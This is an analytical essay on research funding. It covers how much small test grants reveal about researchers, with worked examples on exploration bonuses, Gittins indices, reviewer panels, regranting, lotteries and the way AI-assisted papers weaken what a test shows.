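Heavy tails are a well-known argument for running many small tests, but the argument relies on more than the tail. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), later published as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), studies experiments in which a company shows some users a new version of a web page and others the old one. The company has a limited number of users and must choose between a few large experiments and many small ones. Many small ones are better if the tail is heavy enough, because even a noisy experiment can detect an enormous success. The tail is heavy enough if the chance that an idea's value exceeds some large x falls more slowly than 1/x³ as x grows. In about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search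 engine Bing, the tail was much heavier than that.

In this model, the lasting quality of ideas has a heavy tail. A change that really helps users during the experiment keeps helping them afterwards, and after seeing the results, the company adopts only the changes it expects to be good. The return-distribution model has neither feature. The 2018 paper also warns that faulty experiments can produce a few huge false results, which could make the true effects look heavy-tailed when they aren't. A funder with a few spectacular past grants has a similar problem, because it can't tell from the returns alone whether it found exceptional people or was very lucky.

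*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) further weakens the link between heavy tails and running many small experiments. It divides a fixed pool of 250 million units equally among experiments. Even when the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best policy over a wide range of assumptions is to run many more, smaller experiments than companies do now. This result assumes that untested ideas are plentiful and that running another experiment costs nothing. The second assumption doesn't hold for grants, because somebody has to read each application and judge the result.

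### Spending $520,000 in two ways

Testing ten of the invented applicants would cost a funder $200,000. On average 1.6 pass, and follow-on grants to them cost another $320,000, for a total of $520,000. The ten small projects are worth $100,000 and the follow-on work is worth 1.6 × $493,750 = $790,000, so the programme returns $890,000.

The funder could instead give the $520,000 to an established group that reliably produces work worth 1.2 times what it costs, which would return $624,000. A funder comparing only the projects would choose the established group because it returns $1.20 per dollar, while the ten tests return 50 cents.

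The table adds two other ways of spending the money.

| Use of $520,000 | Expected return | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tests, then follow-on grants to those who pass | $890,000 | $1.71 |
| An established group | $624,000 | $1.20 |
| Follow-on grants to untested applicants | $494,000 | $0.95 |
| Ten tests, then as many follow-on grants to applicants chosen at random | $404,000 | $0.78 |

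The first and last rows have the same number of grants of the same sizes, so the $486,000 difference between them comes entirely from using the test results to choose who gets the follow-on money.

These are averages, and any one round could turn out quite differently. There is a 17% chance that none of the ten applicants passes and a 21% chance that three or more do, in which case the funder would need at least $800,000 to support them all. Unless the funder can move money between rounds, it will sometimes have to turn away good people it has found.

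The comparison also leaves out the funder's time. Testing comes out $266,000 ahead of funding the established group, or $26,600 for each applicant tested. If finding ten applicants, reading their work and deciding on the follow-on grants costs more than $266,000 in grantmakers' time, the established group is the better choice. It is also the better choice if it can return more than $1.71 per dollar.

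### When the omission is small

The calculation assumes that researchers who are strong in the first project are always strong in the second. Persistence is the degree to which a researcher who does well once tends to do well again, and it may be much lower than that. Suppose that each researcher has a probability p of being as good in the follow-on project as in the test, and that otherwise their ability in the follow-on project is a fresh draw from the whole pool, in which 10% are strong. The programme then returns

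**$404,000 + $486,000 × p**

With p at 1, this gives the original $890,000. With p at 0, the draws are independent, and choosing by test results is no better than choosing at random. The programme beats the established group only if p is above about 45%. At 50%, it returns $647,000, but its lead is so small that the extra work of running it could easily reverse the result. So the return-distribution model is a reasonable approximation in fields where persistence is low, and adding a large bonus for information there will make the estimate worse.

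If nobody has money for follow-on grants and no employer uses the results, the ten tests cost $200,000 and return $100,000, and adding a value for information is a mistake.

A funder who can already judge the applicants has little to learn from funding them. Four people with regranting budgets from Manifund gave $143,200 to the project that became Timaeus. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland. According to Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, this gave Hubinger extra information about how valuable Hoogland's future research might be. The review values the grant mainly for speeding up the research by months, which is a project return. The result may still have informed funders who did not know Hoogland.

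In the invented example, suppose a mentor's opinion is as accurate as the $20,000 test, and the mentor recommends an applicant. The applicant then has a 44% chance of being strong. If the applicant fails the test, the chance falls to about 21%, assuming the mentor and the test make their mistakes independently. That is still above the 11% at which the follow-on grant breaks even, so the funder should make that grant whatever the test result, and can skip the test and save the $20,000.

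### Counting the same value twice

A funder has to check what its figures for past returns include. If it measured each small grant by the work the grant paid for, the figures leave out the value of the information, and the funder should add it. If it measured grants by recipients' later careers, the figures already include the value of finding good people.

In the invented example, the ten tests cost $200,000 and their projects are worth $100,000. A funder that also credits the tests with all the follow-on work will report a return of $890,000, or $4.45 per dollar. That figure already includes everything the funder gained by learning whom to support. If the funder adds the value of the information, which is $47,000 per applicant or $470,000 in total, it counts that gain twice and reports $6.80 per dollar.

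Even $4.45 is too high, because it leaves out the $320,000 cost of the follow-on grants. Subtracting that cost leaves $570,000, or $2.85 per dollar. Adding the $100,000 from the projects to the $470,000 from the information gives the same total, so a funder can use either method as long as it doesn't mix them.

Scouting value is harder to isolate in real records, because a recipient's later career also reflects skills gained from the grant, any prestige it gave them, and what they would have done without it. Some funders look instead at how much a grantee later raised, as Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) does for Timaeus. That amount also includes any scouting value, but it measures what later funders spent, not what the work was worth. In the group where everyone was equally able, a follow-on funder who mistook luck for talent would give those who passed the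 same $320,000, so the tests would look just as successful by this measure.

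## How much one small project reveals about a person

Unlike the funder in the invented examples, a real funder doesn't know how often strong and ordinary researchers pass its test, and has to judge how much of a project's result is due to the person who did it.

A simple model treats the result as the researcher's ability plus luck. Luck here means everything that would not carry over to the same person's next project, such as a useless dataset, a rival who published first, or a question that happened to have a neat answer. If ability and luck both follow normal distributions, luck averages zero, and luck on one project is unrelated to luck on the next, the funder's best estimate is

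**estimated ability = m + w × (r − m), where w = a² / (a² + e²/n)**

Here m is the average ability of applicants, r is this researcher's average result over n projects, a is the spread (standard deviation) of ability among applicants, and e is the spread of luck. The weight w is how far the funder should move its estimate of the researcher's ability from m towards r. More projects raise the weight because good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

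If the average applicant scores 50, ability has a spread of 10 points and luck has a spread of 20, one project gets a weight of 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. A researcher whose first project scores 90, which about one applicant in 27 would manage, has an estimated ability of only 58. The funder should also expect about 58 from the next project, and should not conclude from the drop that the researcher has become lazy. Four projects that average 90 get a weight of 0.5 and raise the estimate to 70, and it takes sixteen projects to reach a weight of 0.8.

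For a single project, w is also the share of the variance in ability (the square of its spread) that the result accounts for. The $20,000 test in the earlier example was about as informative, since passing or failing accounted for 24% of the variance between strong and ordinary applicants.

Whether such weak evidence is worth paying for depends on how good a researcher has to be for a follow-on grant to break even. Assume that the value of follow-on work rises in step with ability. If the average applicant is exactly at break-even, one project provides 45% of the value of perfect information and four provide 71%. If break-even is one standard deviation above the average, which only about one applicant in six reaches, one project provides about 2% and four provide 30%. The first project would have to score 100 to lift the estimate to 60, and about one applicant in 80 does that well. So one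 project can settle a close decision, but it is a poor way to pick out rare people from a pool that is mostly not worth backing. (The $20,000 test provided 59% of the value of perfect information because the average applicant in that example was already close to break-even.)

### What records of careers show

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, estimated both spreads for physicists, measuring a paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication. In their model, impact is the product of a personal factor Q, which stays the same throughout a career, and a luck factor that varies from paper to paper. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the ability-plus-luck model again. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least 20 years, with at least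 ten papers and at least one every five years.

The logarithm of luck had a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of Q, the personal factor, had a variance of 0.21, so the spread of luck was about twice as large. A physicist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times the typical number of citations, while a paper one standard deviation above average in luck gets about 2.6 times. With these figures, the formula gives one paper a weight of 0.18, four papers 0.47 and twenty papers 0.82. If somebody's first paper gets five times the typical number of citations, the best estimate of their Q is only about 1.3 times the typical value. After twenty papers that do equally well, the estimate rises to about 3.7 times.

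Sinatra and colleagues also found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of the papers they published, from the first to the last. A first project that doesn't produce a highly cited paper is therefore weak evidence about whether a later one will.

Q seemed stable. For 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the researchers estimated Q separately from the earlier and later halves of the career, and for 95.1% the difference was no larger than chance could explain. When they estimated Q over a moving window of papers, chance could explain the fluctuations for about 75%, and the rest varied only slightly more. But the error in estimating Q fell below 10% only after about 20 papers. Few applicants for a first small grant have written that many, and funders can't wait ten years to count the citations.

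The researchers point out that their sample leaves out people who quit science early. Applicants to a fund probably differ more in ability than physicists who have lasted 20 years do, which would make a single project more informative. If the spread of ability equalled the spread of luck, one project would get a weight of 0.5.

Critics have mostly questioned what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues concede that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education or institution. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) simulates a world in which nobody has any talent. Scientists copy references from recent papers and are more likely to copy those to authors who already have many citations. In over half of the simulations, which had 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations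 were purely random, this would happen 0.2% of the time. Reputation that builds on itself can therefore look like talent. Simkin still thinks citations carry some information, since 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest awards in mathematics, are among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians.

Researchers have had the same argument about the arts. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) extended the model to films, music and books, and *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) replied that a high Q may reflect a talent for marketing. A funder has the same difficulty with a newcomer whose first paper has a famous co-author, because the paper's success may reflect the co-author's fame rather than the newcomer's ability.

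Performance may also change during a career. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists and found that 90% had at least one period of unusually high impact. These streaks typically lasted about 3.7 years and could begin at any point. The researchers warn that ignoring them leads to wrong predictions of future impact. If they are right, a good first project is better evidence about the next two years than about the next twenty, which suits a funder deciding on a two-year grant.

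Luck dominates outside science too. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured the impact of programmers' work by how many other software packages came to depend on it. A stable personal factor explained about a quarter of the variance, slightly more than among the physicists. When they split each career into two random halves, the average impact of the two halves correlated at 0.29 for people with at least three works and 0.53 for people with at least ten. They don't treat the factor as pure ability either, because it includes how visible a programmer already is.

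These results suggest that a funder who judges by citations or adoption should give one project a weight of about 0.2. The funder can judge better by reading the work, because citations depend partly on who happened to notice the paper, and a careful reader can ignore that.

### Whether an interview would do as well

An interview costs far less than a grant. Psychologists who study hiring rate interviews and other selection tests by their validity, the correlation between people's scores and their job performance. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered most of the standard estimates, which dated from 1998.

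| Test | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Share of variance explained (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (everybody gets the same planned questions) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.5% |

Most of the old figures were too high because of a faulty correction. Employers have already turned many applicants away, so employees differ from each other less than applicants do, and a test predicts performance less well among them. Analysts scale the correlation up to allow for this. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), the same team explains that analysts took the size of the correction from studies that tested applicants before hiring and applied it to every study.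 About 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, usually hired by some other method, and those results needed little correction. The team advises making no correction without a sound basis for its size. A funder should be equally careful about assuming that its applicants vary much more than Sinatra's physicists.

In the ability-plus-luck model, the correlation between one result and ability is the square root of w. A project with a weight of 0.2 has a correlation of 0.45, slightly higher than the 0.42 of a structured interview. The comparison is rough, because the interview figure varied a lot between settings and is an average over many kinds of job, few of them much like independent research. But a funder who talks to applicants without a plan and then pays $30,000 to find out how good they are could probably have got the same information for less from a structured interview.

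The grant should get credit only for what it adds to the interview. If errors in the project and interview assessments are independent, together they explain about 32% of the variance in ability, compared with 18% for the interview alone. The improvement may still be worth $30,000 when the follow-on grant is large. A project can also reveal things that an hour of questions can't, such as whether somebody finishes what they start without supervision.

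The drop for work samples suggests that watching people do the work is not necessarily the best test. Sackett and colleagues add that work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already have the skill, and are of little use where people learn the job after being hired. Many applicants for small grants are changing fields, so a weak first project from a physicist who took up AI safety three months ago may mostly reflect how little time they have had to learn.

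### A weak researcher or a bad idea

Some of the luck in a project comes from the idea. The funder usually can't remove that luck, but can often find out afterwards whether the idea was good.

Suppose 25% of applicants are strong, and 30% of ideas are sound whether or not the applicant is strong. With a sound idea, strong researchers succeed 80% of the time and others 20% of the time. With an unsound idea, everybody fails. After a failure, the chance that the researcher is strong drops only from 25% to 21%, because most projects would have failed anyway. That chance drops to 8% if the funder learns that the idea was sound, and stays at 25% if the idea was unsound.

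A clear negative result on an unsound idea can be better evidence about a researcher than the application was. If 60% of strong researchers would show clearly why an unsound idea fails, compared with 20% of others, a clear negative result raises the chance that the researcher is strong from 25% to 50%.

When Habryka recommended the 2019 grant to Alex Turner, he endorsed the way Turner worked but not the research on impact measures. Several researchers he had asked shared his doubts about that research. Others were excited about it, and without their support he would have worried that the grant might draw attention away from better approaches. If impact measures had then led nowhere, Habryka would have had little reason to think less of Turner, because he expected that result. A refusal to listen to criticism would have been a much worse sign. But Habryka had seen Turner's working habits before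 he made the grant, so the grant could test them only by showing whether they lasted and led to good research.

A researcher can make this kind of judgement easier by keeping dated notes that show which explanations they considered, when they first saw that something was wrong, and how long they carried on afterwards. Somebody who spots a fatal flaw in the second week and changes course has shown better judgement than somebody who discovers it while writing the final report, even if both have nothing to publish.

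Before an experiment, a researcher can record what they expect, how confident they are, and which result would make them give up the idea. Recording these predictions in advance makes them harder to improve with hindsight. One wrong prediction means little, but a six-month project can include dozens, so the funder gets many small results instead of one, though a single misunderstanding can spoil them all. The funder should also write down in advance what it would count as a bad sign. That makes it harder to excuse every failure by somebody it likes, a danger mentioned earlier in connection with Habryka's view of Guesstimate.

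Mentors see much of this without any paperwork, which is a good reason to adopt the standard mentor evaluations that MATS Research suggested. But mentors may want their own fellows to do well, so an outside opinion helps. In the same round as Turner's grant, another manager recommended three grants for theoretical research and wrote that researchers at MIRI, an AI safety institute, would assess the quality of the work. An outside judgement was especially useful there because he had co-founded a company with one of the recipients.

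A second project helps most when it uses a different idea. On the 50-point scale, if half the variance in luck comes from the idea and half from everything else, the weight on a researcher's average result is as follows.

| Number of projects | Each on a different idea | All on the same idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

If all the projects depend on the same idea, the weight can never rise above one third, because the funder can't tell a good researcher from a lucky choice of topic. McCaslin's two projects, on animal brains and on evolution and deep learning, were a better test in this respect. Daniel Eth complained that both relied on very few data points, and because they shared this weakness, it was more likely to come from her than from the choice of topic.

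### When AI has done much of the work

A finished paper has so far counted as its author's work, but STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer takes this for granted. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that advance or even solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

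In the earlier example, strong researchers passed the $20,000 test 70% of the time, ordinary ones passed 10% of the time, and the information was worth $47,000 per applicant. If AI raises those pass rates to 90% and 60%, 63 of every 100 applicants pass instead of 16. Someone who passes has a 14% chance of being strong instead of 44%, and the information is worth $18,000 per applicant. The projects may be worth more than before, since a correct proof is useful whether a person or an AI wrote it, but the funder learns much less from them about who should get the next grant.

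Ibrahim and Zaki looked for an effect like this in open-source software and didn't find one. They compared the same programmers before 2020 and from 2023 onward, after the release of ChatGPT. The share of impact due to the stable personal factor rose about as much as it had in an earlier group that had simply grown older. This is only slightly reassuring, because the factor's share was about 0.3 before the change and the study could rule out only shifts larger than about 0.23. The data end in September 2025, and the comparison excludes newcomers because everyone in it already had a record from before 2020.

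For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions, prints authors' names and makes the papers public. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video of at least one author explaining the results, their context and the main ideas of the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows AI help with the slides but requires a human author to appear on screen and give the talk. It also allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

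However, viewers can't question a recording, and an author could rehearse a script written by an AI. A recording also shows only the presenter's understanding, not that of the other authors. The organisers describe the rules as experiments, and STOC will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who advise hiring committees to consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. A committee could ask for a "chalk talk" at a blackboard or hold longer interviews about the mathematics, which would be harder to rehearse. Fortnow doubts that paperwork can replace these tests, because people will word their statements about AI use carefully once committees judge them on those statements,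 and many recommendation letters now seem to be written by AI.

Judging researchers on a few chosen papers is already common in Europe. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts gives the German funder DFG and the Dutch funder NWO as examples. This removes the reward for sheer quantity, but people who try more often still have luckier best results. On a scale where average ability is 50, an average researcher who completes twenty projects can expect a best score of about 87, while a researcher with an ability of 60 who completes three can expect about 77. AI makes twenty attempts much easier. A small grant avoids some of this problem because the funder chooses the project before the result is known and sees the result even if it is bad. The recipient can still run many attempts within the project and report only the best, so the funder should ask to see the failed ones.

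Banning AI would make the test less useful, because the recipient will use AI in the follow-on work too. The funder needs to find out what the person adds. It can ask them to explain the work live, then change an assumption and ask what would happen to the result. It can ask why they chose this question, which of the AI's suggestions they rejected, and what mistakes they caught. It can also give them an AI-written paper on the same subject that contains a serious error, and see whether they find the error. Dated notes still help, but an AI can write those too, so they are most useful as a source of questions.

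This kind of conversation needs an interviewer who knows the subject well enough to recognise a bad answer, and such people are scarce. A mentor who has met the researcher every week for months can answer many of the same questions from memory.

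## Whom to test, and who should decide

A funder that can afford only a few small grants is safer choosing people with decent records, but it would learn more by funding people it knows nothing about. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of them can find out what each one pays only by playing it. William Thompson described an early version in 1933 for clinical trials, where a doctor who gives every patient the drug that looks best so far may never find out that another one is better.

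Suppose a funder can make one grant per round, to either Ana or Ben. On the scale used earlier, the average applicant scores 50, ability has a spread of 10 points and luck a spread of 20. Ana has completed four projects, which averaged 60, so the funder's best estimate of her ability is 55. Ben has completed none, so the funder's best estimate of his is 50. A funder that always backs the higher estimate will give Ana the grant and learn nothing about Ben, even though there is about a one in three chance that he is the better researcher.

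The upper-confidence-bound rule avoids this by scoring each candidate on an optimistic view of their ability:

**score = estimated ability + k × u, where u = 1/√(1/a² + n/e²)**

As before, a is the spread of ability, e is the spread of luck and n is the number of projects the candidate has completed. The uncertainty u is the standard deviation of the funder's estimate. The second term, k × u, is the exploration bonus, which shrinks as evidence comes in. The funder chooses k, which is 2 here.

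| Round | Ana | Ben | Who gets the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 + 14.1 = 69.1 | 50 + 20 = 70 | Ben |
| 2 | 55 + 14.1 = 69.1 | 49 + 17.9 = 66.9 | Ana |

Ben gets the first grant. If his project scores 45, his estimate falls to 49 and his bonus falls too, so Ana gets the second grant. If his project scores above about 56, which has a two in five chance of happening, he gets the second grant too.

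Ben wins the first round only if k is above about 1.7. The rule also doesn't account for how many rounds are left. In the last round the funder can't use anything it learns, so it should back Ana.

John Gittins, a statistician, published an exact solution in 1979. It applies to a funder who backs one candidate at a time, indefinitely, discounts the future at a constant rate, and learns about candidates only by backing them. The funder calculates a Gittins index for each candidate separately and backs whoever has the highest. A candidate's index is the guaranteed yearly return at which the funder would be indifferent between taking that return from now on and trying the candidate first, with the right to switch to the guarantee at any time.

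Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, give the formula for a simple case. A candidate has a probability p of being good and producing work worth R a year, and otherwise produces nothing. Conclusive evidence about which it is arrives at an average rate of λ times a year, and the funder discounts the future at a rate of r a year. The index is then

**p × R × (r + λ) / (r + p × λ)**

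Suppose a newcomer has a 25% chance of producing work worth $200,000 a year, for an expected value of $50,000 a year. If λ is 1 and r is 0.1, the index is about $157,000. The funder should therefore try the newcomer even if an established researcher would reliably produce $150,000 a year, because it can drop a newcomer who fails and keep one who succeeds for many years. If evidence takes four years to arrive on average instead of one, the index falls to about $108,000. If evidence takes one year but r is 1, perhaps because the funder expects AI to take over the research soon, the index is $80,000.

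### Learning about one researcher while funding another

Unlike a gambler, who has to play a slot machine to learn about it, a funder can investigate a newcomer while keeping most of its money with an established researcher. Lizzeri and colleagues study this case using a decision-maker who can put money into one of two projects and direct attention to either.

Suppose the established researcher reliably produces $60,000 a year. If the funder has to move its whole budget to the newcomer to learn anything, it should do so whenever the newcomer's chance of being good is above about 4%. If it can investigate on the side, it should move the budget only when that chance reaches 30%, the point where the newcomer's expected output matches the established researcher's. So the exploration bonus belongs in the decision about who gets a small grant, and a funder that can make small grants has much less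 reason to gamble with large ones. (In the model, attention is limited but costs nothing. A small grant does cost money, so the funder still has to check that the information is worth the price.)

When a funder is unsure about both its current grantee and a newcomer, it should investigate the one it could learn more useful things about. Suppose the grantee has a 60% chance of producing $100,000 a year, the newcomer has a 20% chance of producing $200,000, and each would otherwise produce nothing. The grantee's expected output is $60,000 and the newcomer's is $40,000. Investigating the newcomer has a 20% chance of revealing someone who produces $140,000 more than the grantee is expected to, which is worth $28,000 a year on average. Investigating the grantee has a 40% chance of revealing that they produce nothing, in which case switching to the newcomer would gain an expected $40,000, so it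 is worth $16,000 a year on average.

If the newcomer could produce only $70,000 at best, the same calculation values investigating the newcomer at $2,000 and investigating the grantee at $5,600. The value of investigating the newcomer depends on whom they would replace, so the funder can't decide whom to investigate by scoring each candidate separately. A candidate can become less worth investigating as their prospects improve, because the funder has less to learn.

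Lizzeri and colleagues also prove that a decision-maker who can do even a little investigation of projects they aren't backing will eventually back the best one, whereas one who learns only from the project they back may settle permanently on a worse one. This result can fail when a series of people each decide for a short time, because nobody stays long enough to benefit from a slow investigation. A fund whose managers serve for a year or two has this problem unless it rewards them for what their successors learn.

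### An exploration bonus in hiring

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested an exploration bonus on the records of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company. The applications were for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, and ran from January 2016 to April 2019. At the first stage, recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based only on what they had submitted online. Even after this screening, only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

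The researchers compared these recruiters with two algorithms. Both started with the results of 2,617 interviews from before 2018 and chose among the 39,947 people who applied afterwards. One used supervised learning, the standard method, to pick the applicants most likely to get and accept a job offer if interviewed. The other made the same prediction but added an exploration bonus (k = 1.96) for applicants whose characteristics were rare among the people it had learned from. Both updated their predictions after every 100 applicants.

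Nobody knows how applicants rejected without an interview would have done in one, so the researchers worked around this problem in three ways. First, they had the supervised algorithm and a model of the recruiters' preferences each pick from the applicants the company had interviewed. The company had hired 17% to 20% of those picked only by the algorithm, compared with 5% to 8% of those picked only by the recruiters' model.

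They then estimated results for everyone the algorithms would have chosen, using interviewed people with similar backgrounds. The hiring rates in the table come from these estimates, which would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something in the rejected applications that wasn't in the data.

To check, the researchers used the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters. Some recruiters were much stricter than others, and if recruiters could spot hidden quality, the strict ones should have picked better people, but they didn't. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to get the job.

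| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Algorithm with exploration bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The exploration bonus made the pool of interviewees far more diverse, although the researchers hadn't designed the algorithm to do that. When they removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, the Black and Hispanic share was still 14%. When they added a quota matching the applicant pool to supervised learning, its hiring rate fell to about 10%.

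But the bonus doesn't explain why the algorithms beat the recruiters, since the algorithm without it had the higher hiring rate. Exploring seems to have led to slightly fewer hires. By the end of the 16 months, the two algorithms' choices looked about equally good, but the estimates were noisy and the researchers saw no sign that either algorithm had learned much. The evidence that exploration helps comes from their simulations, in which one group of applicants steadily improved and the exploring algorithm detected the change sooner. Success here also means only that the company hired the applicant, and just 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the earlier period had performance ratings.

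Grant reviewers can fall into the same trap as the supervised algorithm. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes two researchers who want to study AI-driven news systems. One works on a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. The other works on a language with few speakers and might need a year just to create the conditions for research. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always choose on that basis, the lack of past research on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied.

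Funders can also check their own managers the way the researchers checked recruiters. A fund that assigns applications to its managers at random can see whether the strict managers' grantees do better than the lenient managers'. If they don't, the strictness is probably saving money without improving the choice of people.

The learning itself is much harder to copy, and a small fund can't expect to tune an exploration bonus from its own data. A funder would need about 200 results to estimate a new group's true pass rate of 16% to within 5 percentage points. Those grants would cost $4 million at $20,000 each, and each result would take six months or more. The company held that many interviews about every six weeks. A small fund can still set aside a few grants for kinds of applicants it has rarely funded, and it should start with kinds it expects to see again. If it funds somebody with a unique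 background, it learns about that person but very little about its later applicants.

### The cost of reading applications

A funder must first choose which applicants to test. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) describes a round in which the blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications. Most of the awards it describes were between $5,000 and $100,000. Volunteer experts assessed the shortlist, but some good ideas went unfunded because nobody could study them closely enough to feel comfortable backing them. About 100 more people had offered to help, but the organisers had no applications that clearly matched their expertise.

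That is nearly 16 applications for every award. If each one takes an hour to assess, and an assessor's hour is worth $100, assessment costs about $1,600 per award. This adds 3% to the cost of a $50,000 grant and 31% to the cost of a $5,000 grant. At four hours per application, assessment costs $6,200 per award, which is more than the smallest grants. If each applicant spends five hours applying, applicants spend a total of 78 hours for every award.

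A review is itself a test, so it can't be worth more than perfect information. Suppose half the applicants for a $5,000 grant would produce work worth $10,000 and the rest would produce nothing. Funding everyone breaks even, and a reviewer who never made a mistake would add $2,500 per application. A funder that spends more than that on each review would do better to fund every applicant without reviewing them.

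AI is likely to raise these costs by making applications easier to write. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, reports very high numbers of applications in some of its competitions and wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Its plans include more limits on how many applications a university can submit, as Salmon (2026) describes in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*. Salmon notes that tighter budgets also contribute to the competition for grants. Limits on applications save the funder time partly by making universities sift them first, and some anecdotal evidence suggests that universities are worse at it.

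### One judge or several

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *The philosophy and practicality of Emergent Ventures* that foundations also lose good proposals because too many people can say no. A proposal may need several layers of approval, and staff seldom help their careers by sending a risky one to their superiors, so the proposals that survive are cautious. High fixed costs also discourage very small grants. For example, a $5,000 review doubles the cost of a $5,000 grant but adds only 1% to the cost of a $500,000 grant.

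Cowen decides alone on applications to Emergent Ventures, a grants programme at the Mercatus Center, a research centre where he works. He calls this "a single layer of no". In Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*, he explains that applicants write 1,500 words, and he reads every proposal on paper and asks referees when it makes sense. He expects a lone judge to take more risks, partly because the judge wants a reputation for finding talent. He concedes that a judge might also favour grants that serve the judge's own interests, and advises donors to pick somebody whose rise in status they would welcome.

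Cowen takes no pay for this, so he can promise donors that practically all their money reaches grantees. But he could spend those hours on something else, and his time limits the programme's size. He doesn't expect it to grow tenfold, and would prefer other people to start their own programmes.

The arithmetic supports Cowen's complaint about vetoes but not his preference for a lone judge. The table uses the same invented applicants for $200,000 grants, of whom 10% are strong. It assumes that a judge who reads an application is as accurate as the $20,000 test, and that judges make their mistakes independently.

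| Who decides | Strong applicants approved | Ordinary applicants approved | Expected gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 70% | 10% | $47,000 |
| Three judges, all of whom must agree | 34% | 0.1% | $27,350 |
| Three judges, any of whom can approve | 97% | 27% | $53,450 |
| Three judges, by majority | 78% | 2.8% | $60,200 |

Requiring unanimity is worse than relying on one judge, because it rejects two-thirds of the strong applicants. A majority vote does best, gaining $13,200 more per applicant than a single judge, which easily pays for two more readings. But if the grants are $5,000 and everything else shrinks in proportion, the extra gain is only $330, or $165 for each additional reader. The case for a single judge is strongest for very small grants, and it depends mainly on Cowen's point about fixed costs.

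Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, on the theory that a lone enthusiast sees merit that the average score hides. Wang compared ways of choosing which papers to rescue from 10,625 that ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. Papers with the best average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers drawn at random, while papers with one unusually keen reviewer did no better than random ones.

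This is evidence for pooling opinions, though it doesn't refute Cowen. Wang inferred enthusiasm from the scores, whereas a reviewer with only one real ticket might use it more carefully. Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the papers. Wang also measured average citations, but Cowen is looking for rare successes, which an average can easily miss. Finally, a donor chooses a judge like Cowen for his judgement, while the lone enthusiast on a panel could be anybody.

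Regranting divides the money among many people who each decide alone what to fund. In 2025 Manifund raised $2.25 million for regrantors with budgets of at least $100,000 each, to make grants of roughly $5,000 to $50,000. Regrantors can approach people who haven't applied, and the money can arrive in less than a week. A regrantor may already have worked with the person or read their drafts, and so know things that a fund would have to spend money to find out. Regrantors also have time to advise grantees, which a manager responsible for hundreds of grants usually doesn't.

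The drawback is that regrantors learn the least from funding people they already know well, and may never hear of the strangers for whom an exploration bonus would be largest. Several of Manifund's 2025 regrantors had themselves received money from regrantors earlier. Choosing past grantees gives budgets to people with good records, but it could also keep the money within one social circle. A donor can reduce the problem by choosing regrantors who don't know each other, or by also running an open application round.

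### Drawing lots

Some funders now use a partial lottery instead of ranking every good application. Reviewers reject applications below a quality threshold, and the funder draws lots among the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have done this.

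There is some reason to distrust fine rankings of grant proposals. Wang reviews a study of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. When one grant led to a highly cited paper and another didn't, reviewers had ranked the first one higher only 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In an Australian study, 59% of the 620 grants that won funding would sometimes have missed out with a different set of reviewers.

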